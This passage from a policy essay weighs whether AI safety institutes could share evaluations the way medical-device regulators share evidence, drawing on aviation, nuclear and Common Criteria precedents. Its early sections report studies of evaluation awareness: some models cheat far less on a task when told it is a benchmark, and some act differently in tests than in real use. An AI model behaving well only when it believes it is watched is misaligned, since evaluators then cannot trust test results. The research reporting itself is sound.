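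A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models behaved much as usual when their output stated that they were in a test. Most of this research used English only.

Newer models may be different. In November 2026 peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a task that tempts a model to cheat. The researcher ran it with and without an opening sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

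| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If one institute included the sentence and another left it out, one would report that cheating fell by 46 percentage points between the two versions and the other that it fell by 23, though both would have run the test correctly. The exact figures are weak evidence, because the experiment covered a single task over a couple of days and its author calls it tentative. Four days earlier, the same researcher had published evidence that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious.

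Anthropic's own figures also show a rise. Its investigators found internal signs that the model regarded a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Without that information, a foreign official cannot correct the score.

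*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, contrary to what one might expect. Telling a model what the test measured changed the results, and a false description pushed them the other way, but telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. A model that wrongly thinks a test is about speed, for example, might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

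Test awareness makes shared evidence harder to interpret. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that this can miss the problem. In six open-weight models, internal activity differed detectably between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet at most about 6% of the models' written answers showed any sign of awareness. The two signals hardly matched from one prompt to the next. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

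The institutes would also have to agree on how to measure test awareness. Li and colleagues found that the wording of the questions mattered, and that the ranking of the models under study could change depending on which models the real conversations came from. Their software works with any test built in Inspect, which many of the Network's members already use, so a common measure looks feasible.

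Checking whether a test predicts real behaviour is harder. Hsu and Arnesen could do it because OpenAI has records of real use, which a national institute does not have. Factory auditors can arrive unannounced so that a company has no chance to tidy up first. But a surprise test of a model has to look like ordinary work, and the developer knows best what that looks like.

### Rivals in one forum

As of March 2026, China and Russia sit on the IMDRF's management committee with the United States and the European Union, according to *International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)*, a page by Singapore's Health Sciences Authority. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the Network, although eight of its ten members also take part in the IMDRF.

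China's participation is more than nominal, at least by its own account. IMDRF's September 2026 report covers 35 documents. China says it fully follows 23 of them, and the United States says it fully follows 21. China has implemented at least part of every document except a common data set that lets regulators exchange reports of harm. Russia has not implemented the data set either, while the other ten members all follow at least part of it. Neither China nor Russia takes part in the single audit program. Both therefore share vocabulary and methods with Western regulators, but much less evidence.

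Bucknall and colleagues would expect this pattern, because they judge shared protocols to be relatively safe for rivals to work on together, since protocols contain what everyone already knows. They consider joint evaluations riskier, since these can expose security information and give a rival access to models and test systems. They cite the United States' decision during the Cold War to give the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

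On this reasoning, China could help write guidance on language model tests without seeing any American model. Test awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, might be a good subject, because developers in both countries face the problem and a better way to detect it reveals little about how to build a weapon.

The IMDRF is only modest evidence that this would work. China was at its founding meeting in 2011, when relations were better, and staying in a forum is easier than joining one. Governments also gain no strategic advantage from another country's faulty heart valves, whereas the American institute lists countering "authoritarian influence" among its aims in the Network. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states use standards bodies to promote their own interests, which is a reason for caution about any country's drafts.

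### What other precedents would predict

Researchers have compared AI with several other regulated technologies, and the comparisons point in different directions.

The proposal that borrows most directly from device regulation is to approve models before release, as the FDA does for the riskiest devices. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering such a system for frontier AI, but only after governments take several preparatory steps. It acknowledges that an approving agency would have to protect both national security and individual rights. If this is the right model, national approval powers would come before international agreement, as they did for devices.

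Governments following aviation's precedent would share incident reports before test scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points out that airlines and authorities must report incidents and exchange what they learn. The device record partly supports this approach, since the IMDRF's codes for describing adverse events are among its most widely adopted documents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's strict documentation rules, which let reviewers trace software through its whole life. It adds that the comparison fails in some respects, because AI can gain abilities that nobody foresaw and can cause harm while still in development.

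Comparing AI to nuclear technology instead of medical devices leads to a different prediction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear comparison. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, and most of those also stress that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Several authors therefore prefer to control advanced chips. Governments would then agree on hardware before tests, and rivals would sign only when both felt vulnerable. In the 1940s the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China might see a testing standard drafted in Washington the same way.

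Regulatory institutions take a long time to build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules and an international agency for AI, and notes that national regulation of nuclear power developed over seventy years.

Computer security may be the closest precedent, though it gets less attention. The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports that governments merged separate American and European schemes into this standard so that countries could recognise each other's certificates. A private laboratory checks each product against a "security target", a document in which the developer defines what the evaluation covers. Similarly, under the EU's Code for AI, a company sets its own risk tiers. In both systems,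 a good result means the product met its maker's description, which may be narrower than the buyer assumes.

The Common Criteria show that governments can share evidence about security software, but the arrangement has weaknesses. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) counted 17 national schemes that issue certificates. The American scheme listed certified products for two years, and most others listed them for five. Almost 46% of the people surveyed saw a lack of mutual recognition between the countries where they sold. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of how these evaluations fail, includes products whose settings drift from the certified version, and treats AI and continuously updated software as unsolved problems. AI developers update their models frequently, so a Common Criteria for AI would face this unsolved problem from the start.

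### The case against the comparison

A critic could say that device regulators and AI institutes do different jobs. Device regulators cooperate to avoid repeating checks on products they can keep off the market. Governments test frontier models to find out whether a dangerous ability exists, which is closer to intelligence work. They share intelligence selectively with allies they trust, without needing a forum of 47 regulators. Britain's plan to share AI findings with Canada through Five Eyes channels fits this description better than anything in the device record.

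The critic could add that mistakes are harder to correct with AI models. A hospital can return a faulty pump, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if a government learns that the foreign test it relied on was wrong. Device cooperation also moved slowly, and its habit of starting with definitions could leave officials content with a shared vocabulary while models become dangerous.

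Much of this is right, especially for tests of hacking and weapons. It is less convincing for the institutes' other tests, such as whether an agent leaks personal data or a model is less safe in Telugu than in English. Those are ordinary questions of product quality, the results are seldom secret, and a regulator in any country might want to use them.

A comparison between two fields can be useful because of their differences. Hatz found that writers on nuclear history often use it to show what will not work for AI, and the device record can be used in the same way. Device regulators had legal powers, stable products and decades of practice, yet most still make the final decision on each product themselves. The AI institutes have fewer of these advantages, so they would need some other reason to expect a shared decision.

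The comparison also holds better for companies than for models. The single audit program examines a manufacturer's procedures. An AI developer's procedures for testing, security and reporting change more slowly than its models, so an audit of them would stay useful for longer than an evaluation of a model.

The critic also overlooks an advantage AI has over devices. A testing standard for frontier models needs only a handful of developers, while the audit program needed thousands of manufacturers. But when so few companies matter, their home government can decide which other countries see a new model, as Britain learned in September.
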